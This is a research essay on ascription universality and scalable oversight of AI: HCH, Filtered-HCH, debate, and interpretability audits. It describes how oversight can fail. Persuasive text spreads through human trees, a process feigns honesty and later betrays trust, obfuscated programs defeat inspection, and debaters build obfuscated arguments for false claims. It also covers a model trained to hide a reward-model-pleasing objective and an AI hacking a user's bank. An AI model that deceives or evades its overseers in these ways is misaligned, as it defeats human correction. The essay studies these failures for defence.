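Mistakes in the utility function are dangerous because the planner searches for plans that score well. Suppose a factory can use any of a million production plans, and a few of them poison a river in a way the utility function can't detect. If poisoning the river also makes production cheaper, the planner will tend to choose one of those plans, even though a randomly chosen plan would almost certainly be harmless.

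Shah considers universality at least necessary for solving this problem. Any fact the model knows could be relevant to how good a plan is, so the utility function needs access to it. If HCH is universal and we use it to evaluate plans, it will know about the poisoned river whenever the model does.

He was less sure that universality would be sufficient. We would have to say that the simulation knows whether people are happy, although it only tracks their particles. Whether we can say that depends on which ascriptions we count as reasonable, and on whether an actual overseer could do the translation into English. With the incentive argument, we could assume that the overseer had an estimate of U, but in this design getting that estimate is most of the problem.

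### Something hostile inside HCH

Several of these proposals depend on HCH, which Christiano also considered a possible source of danger. An HCH tree might contain 10¹⁰⁰ humans, who pass ideas to one another as questions and answers. They are more likely to pass on some ideas than others. Across so many humans, this selection could be much stronger than the evolution that produced our species, and it might produce something with goals of its own.

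For example, suppose a tree is working on a bank's investment policy, and one answer includes an unusually persuasive paragraph. It convinces the human who reads it to recommend a certain company and to copy the paragraph into her own answer. The same thing happens at each level above, so the paragraph reaches the top even though every human in the tree means well.

Christiano's solution is to have HCH check its own work, using two procedures that call each other. Filtered-HCH answers questions, as HCH does:

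1. A human receives a question. She can put subquestions to further instances of Filtered-HCH, and then she writes an answer.
2. Filter receives a transcript of all the questions and answers that led to hers.
3. If Filter finds no problem, Filtered-HCH returns her answer. Otherwise it returns the symbol ⟂, which means that there is no usable answer.

Filter checks a transcript in the following way:

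1. It asks Filtered-HCH for the best argument that the transcript is problematic.
2. It asks Filtered-HCH whether, in light of that argument, we should treat the transcript as problematic.
3. It goes through these steps three times and accepts the majority verdict.

Since each procedure calls the other, each call has to pass on a smaller budget than it received, or the process would never end.

The humans in the original tree trust the answers they get from below because they couldn't do their work otherwise, while the humans in Filter treat the same text as possibly hostile. In the bank's case, the first human to read the persuasive paragraph took it as advice, but a human in Filter reads it as evidence in an investigation. Searching for an argument in this step resembles debate, because one human can point out that the same paragraph appears in forty answers and another only has to confirm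 it.

The verdict is always yes or no, so Filter can take a majority vote. Voting wouldn't work for most questions we want HCH to answer, because three humans who each write an investment policy will write three different ones.

### How much the vote helps

Suppose a computation with budget n turns malicious with probability ε = 0.0001, whatever the question is and whatever has happened elsewhere in the tree. Checking it takes ten times the budget, so k = 10, and each check turns malicious with probability p = kε = 0.001. A single check therefore goes wrong ten times as often as the computation it is checking. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three checks do. The probability of this is

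3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million.

A malicious answer gets through only if the original computation turns malicious and the vote also goes wrong. The probability of both is at most 3 in a million, however strongly the two failures are correlated. If they were independent, it would be 3 in ten billion. Without Filter, the probability of a malicious answer would be 100 in a million.

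The result is sensitive to how much work a check takes. With k = 100, each check goes wrong with probability 0.01, and the vote goes wrong with probability 298 in a million, which is more than the original 100 in a million. The vote therefore no longer gives a useful bound unless we assume that the failures are unrelated. For ε = 0.0001, the break-even point is k ≈ 58. Shah gives the general condition that k²ε must be much smaller than 1.

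This calculation also assumes that a check always spots a malicious transcript unless the check itself has turned malicious. Universality is supposed to justify this. If something inside the tree is trying to break HCH, it in some sense knows why its attempt could work, and a Filtered-HCH that dominates it will know too. Suppose instead that 10% of malicious transcripts use a trick that no human in Filter understands. All three checks will miss these, so malicious answers will get through with a probability of at least 10 in a million, and adding more votes won't lower it below that.

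The checks also have to fail independently, which is doubtful because they all involve the same kind of human and the same transcript. Suppose one tenth of each check's failures have a cause that affects all three. All three checks then fail at once 100 times in a million, so the vote goes wrong about 102 times in a million and almost all of the benefit disappears.

The problem is even worse if an input reliably makes humans fail. Suppose the persuasive paragraph corrupts 90% of the checks exposed to it. A majority vote of three checks then goes wrong with probability 3 × 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 = 0.972, compared with 0.9 for a single check. Majority voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it helps only when each check is more likely to be right than wrong.

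Christiano hoped to deal with such inputs in another way. Anything malicious in the tree has to run on top of well-meaning humans, so he hoped that only a small part of a computation could be malicious. A small instance of Filtered-HCH might then detect that part, while being too small for the malicious computation to run inside it. For example, if the paragraph persuades people only when they read all 200 words, humans who each see ten words could examine it safely and combine what they find.

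A piece too small to do harm may also be too small to arouse suspicion. Each group of ten words may look innocent, and the humans have to pass one another enough information to recognize the pattern without passing on the paragraph itself. Shah said he particularly didn't understand this part of the proposal, and he wanted a concrete example of how something malicious could run on top of humans who read only inputs they can handle safely. Without such an example, it is hard to tell whether small instances could detect it.

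### The Filter as a safety board

*Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), which a mentorship program participant wrote under Evan Hubinger's guidance, tries to extend the construction. It replaces "beliefs" in Christiano's definition with a list of intelligible facts that shape a system's actions. It also names Filter's two questions. "Info" asks for the most useful way to figure out whether HCH's results are problematic, and "Trouble" asks whether they are problematic according to that method.

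The post explains the idea with a story. A team of humans in an HCH has a long record of successful social programs, as measured by its own metrics. It finds that turning everyone's skin blue would beat every earlier program on these metrics. A human council finds a plausible reason for the plan and approves it, and a third of the world's people have blue skin before anyone stops it. In a second version of the story, Info finds signs in medical data and literature that people would hate the change. Trouble agrees that the plan is unacceptable, and the program ends after four people.

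This is a different job from the one Christiano had in mind. The team in the story isn't hostile and doesn't know its plan is bad, so an overseer that knew only what the team knew would approve the plan too. Info and Trouble catch the mistake because they know things the team doesn't. Universality alone requires an overseer to know only what the system it checks knows and what we know ourselves.

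The author acknowledged that the post doesn't formally define the Filter and wrote, "I would barely say it exists." A reader asked why the Filter would be better than telling human overseers to be careful with anything that might go wrong. Careful overseers might well be enough for the blue-skin plan, because ordinary people could have predicted most of the objections. But they would be little help against a persuasive paragraph somewhere in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ humans, because no council could read the whole tree.

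## Kinds of computation that are hard to dominate

An overseer might seem able to ignore methods it doesn't understand, because dominance depends on what we expect. If C uses a clever trick we don't understand, its beliefs may be excellent, but we have no reason to expect them to be. If we do understand the trick and trust it, the overseer can presumably use it too, which would make C fairly easy to dominate.

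In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano answers that we often trust a method because it has worked, without knowing why. Suppose C starts with a set of labeled images, searches through simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program, f, on a new image. We expect f to label the new image correctly because it has done well on the others. Its record also gives us some reason to trust what it works out along the way, so the overseer has to know all of that too. A simple f might detect a curve typical of dogs, and a more sophisticated one might deduce a great deal about the scene.

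Christiano considered limiting his definition to searches of this kind. He kept it general partly because a search can be hidden inside a larger computation, such as a big group of people who pass on whichever ideas seem to work.

He then discussed four cases in what he called an extremely informal way. In the first three, C finds a program f that correctly answers historical questions and uses it to answer new ones. The overseer is HCH. He hopes HCH can reason like a careful Bayesian, judging each hypothesis by its prior and by how well it predicts the data.

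### Deduction from learned axioms

In the first case, f makes a short series of deductions from the facts it is given and some axioms, then gives an answer that fits its conclusions. The axioms might include the rules of poker and "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". We credit C with believing every statement that f deduces.

The overseer can work out how likely the historical data would be if the axioms were true. Suppose C has considered a thousand possible signs that Bob is bluffing, and f uses the twitch. According to its axiom, Bob is bluffing in 75% of the hands in which his eye twitches. If twitching has nothing to do with bluffing, he is bluffing in 50% of them. The overseer starts by giving the axiom a probability of 1 in 1,000, because C had a thousand signs to choose from. It then looks at 40 hands in which Bob's eye twitched and finds that he was bluffing in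 30. The axiom makes this result more likely by a factor of

(0.75/0.5)³⁰ × (0.25/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 187

The odds rise from 1:999 to 187:999, a probability of 16%. After 80 hands with 60 bluffs, the factor is about 35,000 and the probability is 97%. The low prior matters because, out of a thousand meaningless signs, a few will fit 40 hands fairly well by luck.

Once the overseer is confident in the axiom, it can follow f's deductions and reach the same conclusions. If f concludes that Bob was probably bluffing in a hand where nobody saw his cards, the overseer will conclude this too.

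Christiano had studied similar inferences as a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2014) introduces his algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. He treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that the observations could be evidence for abstract mathematical facts.

However, not every prior lets a Bayesian apply a general pattern to a new case. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes a flaw that Christiano noticed in a prior proposed by Abram Demski. In a scaled-down version, we learn that exactly 90 out of 100 unrelated statements are true. Demski's procedure goes through the statements in a random order that favors short ones, and flips a fair coin to decide whether each is true. After about 20 flips it has declared ten statements false, so it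 has to declare the rest true. The shortest statements therefore get a probability of about 50% instead of 90%. An overseer with such a prior could know that f is right 90% of the time and still give its next answer only about a 50% chance of being right.

Even with a better prior, the poker data wouldn't directly support a conclusion by f that Bob was lying when he said he had repaid a loan. The axiom is about lying, but the data is only about bluffing at poker. "Bob's eyes twitch when he bluffs at poker" fits the 80 hands equally well, so the data doesn't change the relative odds that the prior gave the two axioms.

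### Alice and Bob in a simulated room

In the second case, f answers questions by simulating a physical situation. It sets up the starting conditions, uses a physics model M to predict what happens next, and reads its answer off the result. The overseer can become confident in M the same way it became confident in the axiom about Bob, by checking how well M's consequences fit the data.

We credit C with believing everything that the outcome of the simulation implies, which can be a lot. Suppose the question is how warm a room will get, and f simulates every atom in the room, including those in Alice and Bob. If Bob is about to confess that he gambled away Alice's savings, the simulation includes his confession as a pattern of vibrations in the air. Christiano assumes that some reasonable procedure credits C with beliefs about Alice and Bob, so the overseer has to extract those beliefs from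 a list of atoms.

The overseer can search for a bridging hypothesis, a guess about how the quantities inside a computation correspond to things we have names for. One hypothesis might be that a certain cluster of atoms is Bob and that certain vibrations are his speech. If the overseer has a recording of an earlier conversation in the room, it can check whether the hypothesis recovers the right words. It can also check the hypothesis against what it knows about people, such as that they don't jump instantly from one chair to another and that they mostly speak in sentences. A wrong hypothesis will usually produce gibberish, like a wrong key to a cipher.

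Christiano hoped that finding the bridge wouldn't be much harder than finding M. C selected M because M helped answer questions about ordinary things, like the temperature of a room. To answer them, f already has to translate a description of the room into atoms, and the atoms back into an answer, so the overseer may be able to start from a partial bridge.

This is less convincing for things we can't observe, such as what Bob is thinking. One hypothesis might identify a pattern in his brain with what he intends to do, and another might identify a different pattern with what he would say he intends. If Bob was honest in every recorded conversation, both hypotheses fit the recordings. (Researchers later faced a similar problem with models that predict what a human would say instead of reporting what they know.)

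### A matrix that forecasts the stock market

Christiano's third case is meant to represent reasoning that works but is alien to us. Here f forecasts whether the stock market will go up today by filling in a matrix A, a square table of numbers. Each row and each column corresponds to a yes-or-no property, X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on, which is 1 if the property holds and 0 if it doesn't. X(0) is "the market goes up". The entry A(i, j) is supposed to be the probability that X(i) and X(j) both hold, so the diagonal entry A(i, i) is the probability of X(i) alone. But nothing in f states what the entries mean. It simply requires them to satisfy certain constraints that such probabilities would have to satisfy:

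- When we know from the context that X(i) holds, A(i, j) must equal A(j, j).
- When X(k) follows from X(i) and X(j) taken together, A(i, j) can't be larger than A(i, k).
- A is positive semidefinite. This means that if we use the table to compute the expected value of (aX(0) + bX(1) + …)², the result is never negative, whatever the constants a, b and so on.

Many matrices satisfy the constraints, and f selects the one with the largest log determinant and outputs A(0, 0) as its forecast. The determinant is a number calculated from the matrix's entries. For a 2×2 matrix, it is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the product of the other two.

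Suppose first that there are only two properties and X(1) is "the market is open today", which we know is true. Then A(1, 1) is 1 and the other three entries equal p, the probability that the market goes up. The determinant is p × 1 − p × p = p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 1/2. So f gives a 50% chance of a rise, which is sensible given that it has no relevant information.

Now let X(2) be "the central bank has secretly decided to cut interest rates", and suppose that a cut guarantees a rise. If q is the probability of a cut, the probability of a cut and a rise together is also q. The matrix is

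| | X(0) | X(1) | X(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X(0) | p | p | q |
| X(1) | p | 1 | q |
| X(2) | q | q | q |

and its determinant is q(1 − p)(p − q). The three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each of them is 1/3. That gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. f forecasts a 2/3 chance of a rise, and its matrix also contains a 1/3 chance of a secret rate cut, which f never outputs. If f has a good record of forecasting the market, we have some reason to take the second number seriously, and the overseer has to know about it.

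If this method gives accurate beliefs, it isn't because it treats all possible situations as equally likely. It does so in the example, where f gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three situations: a rise with a cut, a rise without one, and no rise. But if we add another secret that would also guarantee a rise, such as a planned merger, the market rises in four of the five possible situations. Equal probabilities would then give a 4/5 chance of a rise, while f gives 3/4.

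A better explanation involves entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Choosing the beliefs with the highest entropy is a standard way to avoid assuming more than one knows, and Hahn reports that Christiano suggested defining a prior in a similar way. The log determinant is closely related to the entropy of a bell-curve distribution with the same averages and correlations. *Variational Inference on the Boolean Hypercube with the Quantum Entropy* (2024) describes how Jordan and Wainwright used a slightly modified log determinant as an upper limit on the entropy of yes-or-no quantities. Even for independent fair coins, the limit is about 1.25 bits per coin, while the true entropy is 1 bit.

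In the 2023 post *prizes for matrix completion problems*, ARC offered $5,000 each for solutions to two problems about positive semidefinite matrices. A comment on the post points out that if we know only some of a matrix's entries and fill in the others to maximize the determinant, the inverse of the completed matrix has a zero in every position we filled in. For a bell-curve distribution, such a zero means that two quantities are independent once we know all the others. In the example with two secrets, f likewise treats the cut and the merger as independent once we know that the market will rise. This is often a sensible default, but it is wrong if the bank is cutting rates because of the merger.

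Christiano chose this f partly because an argument of this kind exists, but he didn't think an overseer could rely on it. Finding the argument is a separate problem from finding f, and might be much harder. A version of the argument that humans can understand might also be much longer than f, so even an ideal debate would need more rounds. He also didn't expect every good method to have a clean argument in its favor. He wanted an overseer that could learn from f's success to trust its beliefs.

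### Two facts for one explanation

A Bayesian can learn relatively easily that f forecasts the market well. It is much harder to learn that the third diagonal entry is the probability of a rate cut, and to determine whether to trust that probability. The overseer has to search for another bridging hypothesis, a correspondence between the rows of the matrix and properties of the world.

The right correspondence helps explain f's constraints. The rule that A(2, 0) must equal A(2, 2) would otherwise be an arbitrary feature of the program, but given the correspondence, it follows from our knowledge that a rate cut makes the market rise. If f has thousands of such rules, stating the correspondence may be much simpler than listing them all.

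But even an overseer that has found the correspondence can explain f's success in two ways:

- (a) If we impose the constraints that the correspondence suggests and then maximize the log determinant, we get a matrix that makes good forecasts.
- (b) Under this correspondence, matrices with a higher log determinant describe the real world better.

An overseer that accepts (a) has a reason to trust the forecast but not the 1/3 chance of a rate cut, while one that accepts (b) has a reason to trust the whole matrix. The historical data covers only the forecasts, which both explanations predict equally well, so it can't show which explanation is right.

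Christiano hoped that (b) would have the higher prior because it explains two facts with one claim. If the matrix describes the real world, its entries naturally obey the constraints that real probabilities obey and its forecasts are good. But (a) seems to need two claims, one to connect f's constraints to the world and another to say that its forecasts are good. If the extra claim takes 10 bits to state and each bit halves the prior, (b) starts out 1,024 times as likely as (a), and that ratio stays the same however many forecasts come in.

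(b) could just as easily take 10 more bits to state than (a), and the overseer would then become almost certain that the 1/3 meant nothing, even if the bank really was about to cut rates. Christiano hoped that we would accept the simpler explanation on reflection, and he thought this plausible. He called the discussion "pretty speculative", partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applied to such a case.

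### A reasoner that designs another reasoner

A computation can also deserve trust without a long track record. If a programmer writes an automated mathematician that outputs only statements with a valid proof, the programmer will trust it after a few tests, which mainly check for mistakes in the code. Similarly, an agent might start with strategies that worked in training, then think of a better one and adopt it with little or no testing.

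In Christiano's fourth case, C contains a process f that designs a new reasoner g. We trust g because we trust f and f trusts g. If the overseer dominates f, and f has good reasons to think that g will work, then the overseer knows those reasons. It still has to dominate g, but it can start from everything we know and everything f knows. As long as its method didn't depend on the details of our standpoint 𝔼, it can probably use the same method again. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case, and much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

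The argument has to hold every time a reasoner designs a successor. If the overseer has a 1% chance of missing something important at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability that it misses nothing in 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

A problem also arises if f has to prove that g is trustworthy. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains that, roughly speaking, a mathematical system can only prove the soundness of weaker systems. So if every reasoner had to prove its successor sound, each generation could trust less mathematics than the one before. The post presents Christiano's probabilistic approach to this problem. The obstacle is less serious for his argument about universality, because f can have good reasons to trust g without a proof, including tests.

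### Knowing what the model knows

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment, wondered whether informed oversight amounts to reverse engineering. If the overseer has to understand everything a model does, and trains the model by nudging it toward better behavior, then it is in effect programming the model by hand. Dai doubted that this could compete with ordinary machine learning, which produces programs that nobody has to understand.

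Christiano replied that a universal overseer may use an intuition "because it works". The overseer has to do more only if the intuition also reflects facts that the overseer can't check against the data that led it to trust the intuition. Suppose a mathematician as gifted as Srinivasa Ramanujan has an intuition about why a theorem is true, and we later prove the theorem. The proof gives us some reason to trust his intuition. If the same intuition suggests ten other theorems that nobody can prove, a universal overseer has to take those into account too.

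Some computations, such as linear regression, can take little work to dominate. Suppose we use the prices of 500 houses to fit a formula that adds $2,000 for every square meter of floor space. Christiano thought that linear regression probably doesn't know anything we don't. The $2,000 summarizes a pattern in data we have and doesn't imply anything hidden about the houses. Yet running a regression is much easier than designing such a formula by hand. So an overseer can accept the formula without doing the work that Dai was worried about.

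In harder cases, the overseer has to choose between the hypothesis that a process P produces true statements and the hypothesis that P does so only in the cases we can check. Dai pointed out that the second hypothesis might have a probability of almost 50%, which seems unsafe if we have to rely on such judgments many times. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. He also thought that the second hypothesis probably wouldn't lead to a catastrophe unless P was actively trying to make the system fail.

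Both hypotheses fit the data, so the probability depends on the prior. If "only in the cases we can check" adds 10 bits, the second hypothesis has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, much lower than 50%. Dai's concern about repetition still applies, though. If the errors are independent, an overseer that relies on 1,000 such processes has about a 62% chance of being wrong about at least one.

Christiano agreed that the problem becomes hard if P has goals of its own. P might tell the truth to earn our trust, then exploit that trust later. The hypothesis that P is honest might well be simpler than the hypothesis that it has such a plan. But to dominate P, the overseer has to know about the plan, which P's output doesn't reveal. The extra bits may not protect us because, as in the argument about the Solomonoff prior, nobody has to write the betrayal into the program separately.

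Dai took this to mean that the overseer only has to understand a model well enough to make sure it isn't doing anything malign. Christiano answered that the overseer has to understand which facts the model "knows". This doesn't depend on what we count as malign, and it doesn't require fully understanding what the model is doing. In the stock market case, the overseer has to know that the matrix encodes a 1/3 chance of a rate cut, and whether to believe that estimate. It doesn't need to know why maximizing a determinant is a good way to forecast the market.

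### How hard it is to find a bridge

Whether a bridge is about as easy to find as f itself, as Christiano hopes, is partly an empirical question. ARC's *AlgZoo* provides some evidence from tiny neural networks. In the family that ARC has studied most, each network takes a sequence of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. The researchers fully explained a network with 10 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they believe they more or less understand one with 32. Despite substantial effort, they failed to fully explain one with 432 parameters, which gives the right answer 95.3% of the time.

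The researchers did work out what some of the larger network's neurons do. One approximately stores the largest input before the most recent one, or zero if no earlier input was positive. Another stores how much the most recent input raised that maximum. The researchers found similar descriptions for three more neurons, but most of the remaining 11 have denser connections that are harder to interpret. They also used what they had learned to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version.

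ARC was attempting a harder task than Christiano's overseer would face. It wanted to derive a network's accuracy from its structure, without assuming that the network would do well on new inputs because it had done well on others. By ARC's strictest standard, the surprising facts in an explanation may total no more bits than the selection that went into the network. The explanation of the 10-parameter network takes about 40 bits. An overseer that may rely on a track record doesn't need to explain the accuracy, but it does need to know what the neurons represent. The researchers had trouble with that too, and the network was clearly much easier to train than to interpret.

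In the worst case, inspecting the finished program may be hopeless. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe any program can be obfuscated so that an observer with realistic computing power can learn nothing from its code except how it responds to inputs. If f were obfuscated in this way, C could still use it easily, but the overseer could never find the bridge by reading it. A search for simple programs is unlikely to produce such an f, because obfuscation makes programs far longer, but a process with goals of its own might produce one deliberately. ARC plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms. This resembles the practical version of universality, in which debaters have access to a network throughout its training.

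### Whether every success has an explanation

Suppose f succeeds for no reason that anyone could state in a reasonable amount of space. The overseer could still learn that f works, but it would have no explanation like (b) to favor, and so no good way to decide what else to believe.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tries to make the opposite view precise. It builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The formal version is about reversible circuits, which turn a string of 3n bits into a string of the same length without losing information. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, about 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros should produce outputs that also end in n zeros. For n = 10, that is about 1,000 inputs, and the probability that there are none is roughly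 e⁻¹⁰²⁴.

Some circuits never turn an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n zeros. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. ARC conjectures that every such circuit has a structure that explains the coincidence and can be described fairly briefly. More exactly, there should be an efficient checking program that accepts each of these circuits when given a suitable short hint, while for 99% of random circuits, no hint makes it accept. If the checker had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts think is false.

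Nobody has proved the conjecture, and researchers disagree about the intuition behind it. ARC says it might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense if the conjecture turned out to be false. More recently, ARC has acknowledged that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

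Even if the conjecture is true, it might not be enough for ascription universality. ARC doesn't require humans to understand its explanations, because it plans to pass them to other algorithms, such as its catastrophe estimator. But Christiano's overseer has to state its beliefs in a language like English. It could use an explanation that no human understands, but it would still need a way to get from that explanation to a statement we can understand, such as that the bank is about to cut rates.

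## Whether debate or amplified humans could be universal

Christiano divided the question of whether any overseer could be universal into two parts. The first is whether debate or HCH would be universal with perfect optimization, where every debater finds the best argument. The second is whether real training can come close enough when the overseer gets hints from the model. He preferred to work on the first because he wanted to understand what universality requires without thinking about algorithmic difficulties.

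### Overseers with perfect optimization

Suppose we want to know whether White can force checkmate in two moves. This means there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a move that gives checkmate. Computer scientists call the switches between "there is" and "for every" alternations, so this question has two. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 27,000 lines of play, but perfect debaters need to show the judge only one. The debater who says yes plays White's first move, her opponent plays Black's best reply, and she plays White's second move. The judge only has to check whether the final position is checkmate.

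This debate takes three rounds to settle a question with two alternations. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano hopes that an n-round debate will dominate any beliefs we could ascribe to a fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation. Dominating those beliefs is harder than answering the same question as the computation, because the debate must also reveal whatever the computation worked out along the way.

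*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) suggests that even complex tasks may need only minimal human judgment. It counts the bits of a debate's transcript that a judge must inspect, and proves that this number grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of inputs the answer depends on.

Christiano's second candidate is max-HCH, in which humans evaluate answers instead of writing them. For each question, a perfect optimizer considers every possible answer and returns the one a human would rate highest, and the human can consult max-HCH while deciding. He hoped that max-HCH with a budget of only kn would dominate max-HCH with a budget of n.

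His third candidate uses HCH to implement two functions. Info(a, Q) scores how useful a piece of text a would be for answering the question Q, and Answer(Q, a) answers Q with the help of a. The overseer is then

A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a\*), where a\* is the text with the highest Info score

and the search covers all texts about as long as the description of C. If C searches for a program that forecasts the stock market, one of these texts describes the program it finds. Another might include a guess at what the program's variables mean. The overseer gets the best text without having to look for it. Christiano also hoped that HCH with this kind of advice and a budget of kn would dominate HCH with no advice and a budget of n.

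All three cases depend mainly on perfect optimization. Rohin Shah illustrated this with the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. One agent might approach it through fixed-point theorems, another by studying neural networks, and another by predicting how democracies will respond. A universal overseer has to match any justified conclusion that any of them reaches. If a perfect optimizer can pick out the agent whose arguments matter most, the overseer needs only about as much compute as that agent. The overseer still has to put the agent's conclusions into plain English, and Shah wasn't sure that this would work.

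Nobody can run such an optimizer. If C takes 1,000 bits to describe, there are about 10³⁰¹ possible texts of that length.

### Why the humans can't read everything

A perfect optimizer is also dangerous to the people who evaluate its results. Suppose one page of text in 10²⁰ would persuade any reader to give it the highest score, regardless of its merit. People writing in good faith will almost never produce such a page, but a search over all possible pages will always find one.

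For this reason, Christiano didn't expect any of his candidates to be universal without a limit on what each human reads. The permitted inputs have to be few enough for each human to behave reasonably on all of them, but rich enough for the whole team to remain universal. If there were a billion possible inputs, 8,300 or so people working for a year could test every one, at a minute each. The team as a whole might still misbehave in unusual cases, which Filtered-HCH is meant to address.

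A team working under this limit loses some skills, including translation. The French sentence "Tu me manques" means "I miss you", but word for word it is "you me lack". A team whose members each see one word needs an explicit rule to translate it correctly. Wei Dai pointed out that a translator's skill may be stored in the connections of her brain so that she can use it only by reading a sentence in context, in which case she couldn't write it down for the rest of the team.

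Dai argued that we understand requests in much the same way. We work out what somebody means from everything we know about people, and we balance what they asked for against what they would object to. He expected that breaking this task into small pieces would make the overseer too literal, and that it would often not notice when a request was ambiguous.

Christiano planned for the system to recover lost skills from outside sources, such as books and human experts. Dai thought this would only move the problem. Learning from people in large chunks risks corrupting them and then learning from their corrupted answers, while learning in small chunks misses the same knowledge as before. He also saw no clear advantage over acquiring these skills through ordinary machine learning.

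In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make money, and it hacks into the user's bank without knowing that the user would consider this wrong. Christiano regarded this as incompetence rather than an attempt to escape the user's control, and thought developers could probably avoid it. That may answer the worry about control, but it doesn't help with universality. A language model that learned from millions of whole sentences may know what a request means, and an overseer that doesn't know this isn't universal, even if it means well.

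HCH might instead learn French from the model's own training data, as it was supposed to learn about Bob's twitching eye. Then it wouldn't need any human's feel for the language, but it would have to replace that feel with an enormous amount of explicit reasoning.

### Hints for an imperfect overseer

In real training, hints from C have to replace the perfect search. Christiano's practical candidates give the overseer three kinds of access to a neural network. Suppose the network detects pneumonia in X-rays and has learned to look for a metal marker that appears on images from one hospital with many pneumonia patients.

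- **Shared weights.** Developers train the debaters jointly with the network, so that they use many of the same internal features. A debater may then be able to recognize the marker because the network can.
- **Training data.** A debater, or a human in HCH, can refer to individual examples. She might show the judge that 180 of the 200 training images with the marker came from patients with pneumonia.
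- **Interpretability.** HCH uses tools that reveal what the network is responding to, such as a group of neurons that become active when the marker is present, and that relate this to the training data.

Christiano thought none of these would plausibly be universal without additional mechanisms. For example, sharing weights gives a debater access to a feature but doesn't teach it to describe the feature in English.

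Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such access helps in "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (2025). They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be favored by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about these preferences from invented documents. One document claimed that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

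Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behavior, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret.

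This is encouraging for Christiano's practical version, but four teams is a small sample. The successful teams had both weights and data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much either would have helped alone. It was also a relatively easy case for data access, because the documents that taught the model about reward models were in the training data, where anyone with access could read them. And the teams had to discover only one objective, while a universal overseer has to know everything the model knows.

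### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes debates in which humans played every role. The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. To make the problems hard for the judges, the researchers selected people who passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

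The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what the statement meant, so the researchers added cross-examination. With AI debaters, we can save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and ask that copy what it meant. In the experiments, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point answered instead.

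However, the researchers couldn't find a rule that stopped "obfuscated arguments". These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake, but neither knows where.

A simple example uses RSA-2048, a product of two large primes that appears in Christiano's worst-case scenario. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. She picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he might have to factor the number to know which one to attack.

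Barnes and Christiano didn't think this particular argument would fool anyone, because it is obviously a strange way to show that a number has no factors. But they also gave a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to both debaters, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The debater can then defend each step in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false, and each looks 99.9% likely to be true.

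If the judge checks one step chosen at random, the dishonest debater wins 1,023 times out of 1,024. If we changed the rules so that the honest debater could win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could say the same about any long, correct argument. The two cases look almost the same to the judge, who sees a complicated argument whose steps hold up whenever anyone checks one.

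An experienced physicist may sense that an argument approaches a problem in an unnatural way. This intuition helps only if she can explain it to the judge, and her only reason may be that she has solved many similar problems. Honest arguments can also look unnatural, because the debater has to replace her intuitions with steps that a layperson can follow. Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of two honest arguments, and each map had about 30 claims before it was half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

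With perfect debaters this problem disappears, because the honest one would factor the number. Obfuscated arguments are therefore an objection to practical universality, not to the idealized kind. The objection is especially serious because hints may not help. The model can know that a conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong, and then nothing in its weights would locate the mistake. In that case, the debate fails to establish that the conclusion is false, even though the model knows it is.

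Barnes and Christiano had hoped that they could use debate to supervise any answer supported by an argument that a human could follow step by step, even if the whole argument was exponentially long. They now thought that, with bounded debaters, we could essentially trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which are roughly those with a complete proof short enough for a debater to write down and for a judge to check using random choices.

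Writing everything down is often impractical because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of a computation that humans can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. For example, if the version for humans takes the square of the number of steps, a computation with a million steps becomes an argument with a trillion. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, so a mistake can stay hidden.

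Iterated amplification has an equivalent problem. A question may lead to subquestions that the model can't answer, which can make the final answer wrong. We can't always tell when this has happened without unpacking the whole tree of subquestions.

### A debate in which doubt is enough

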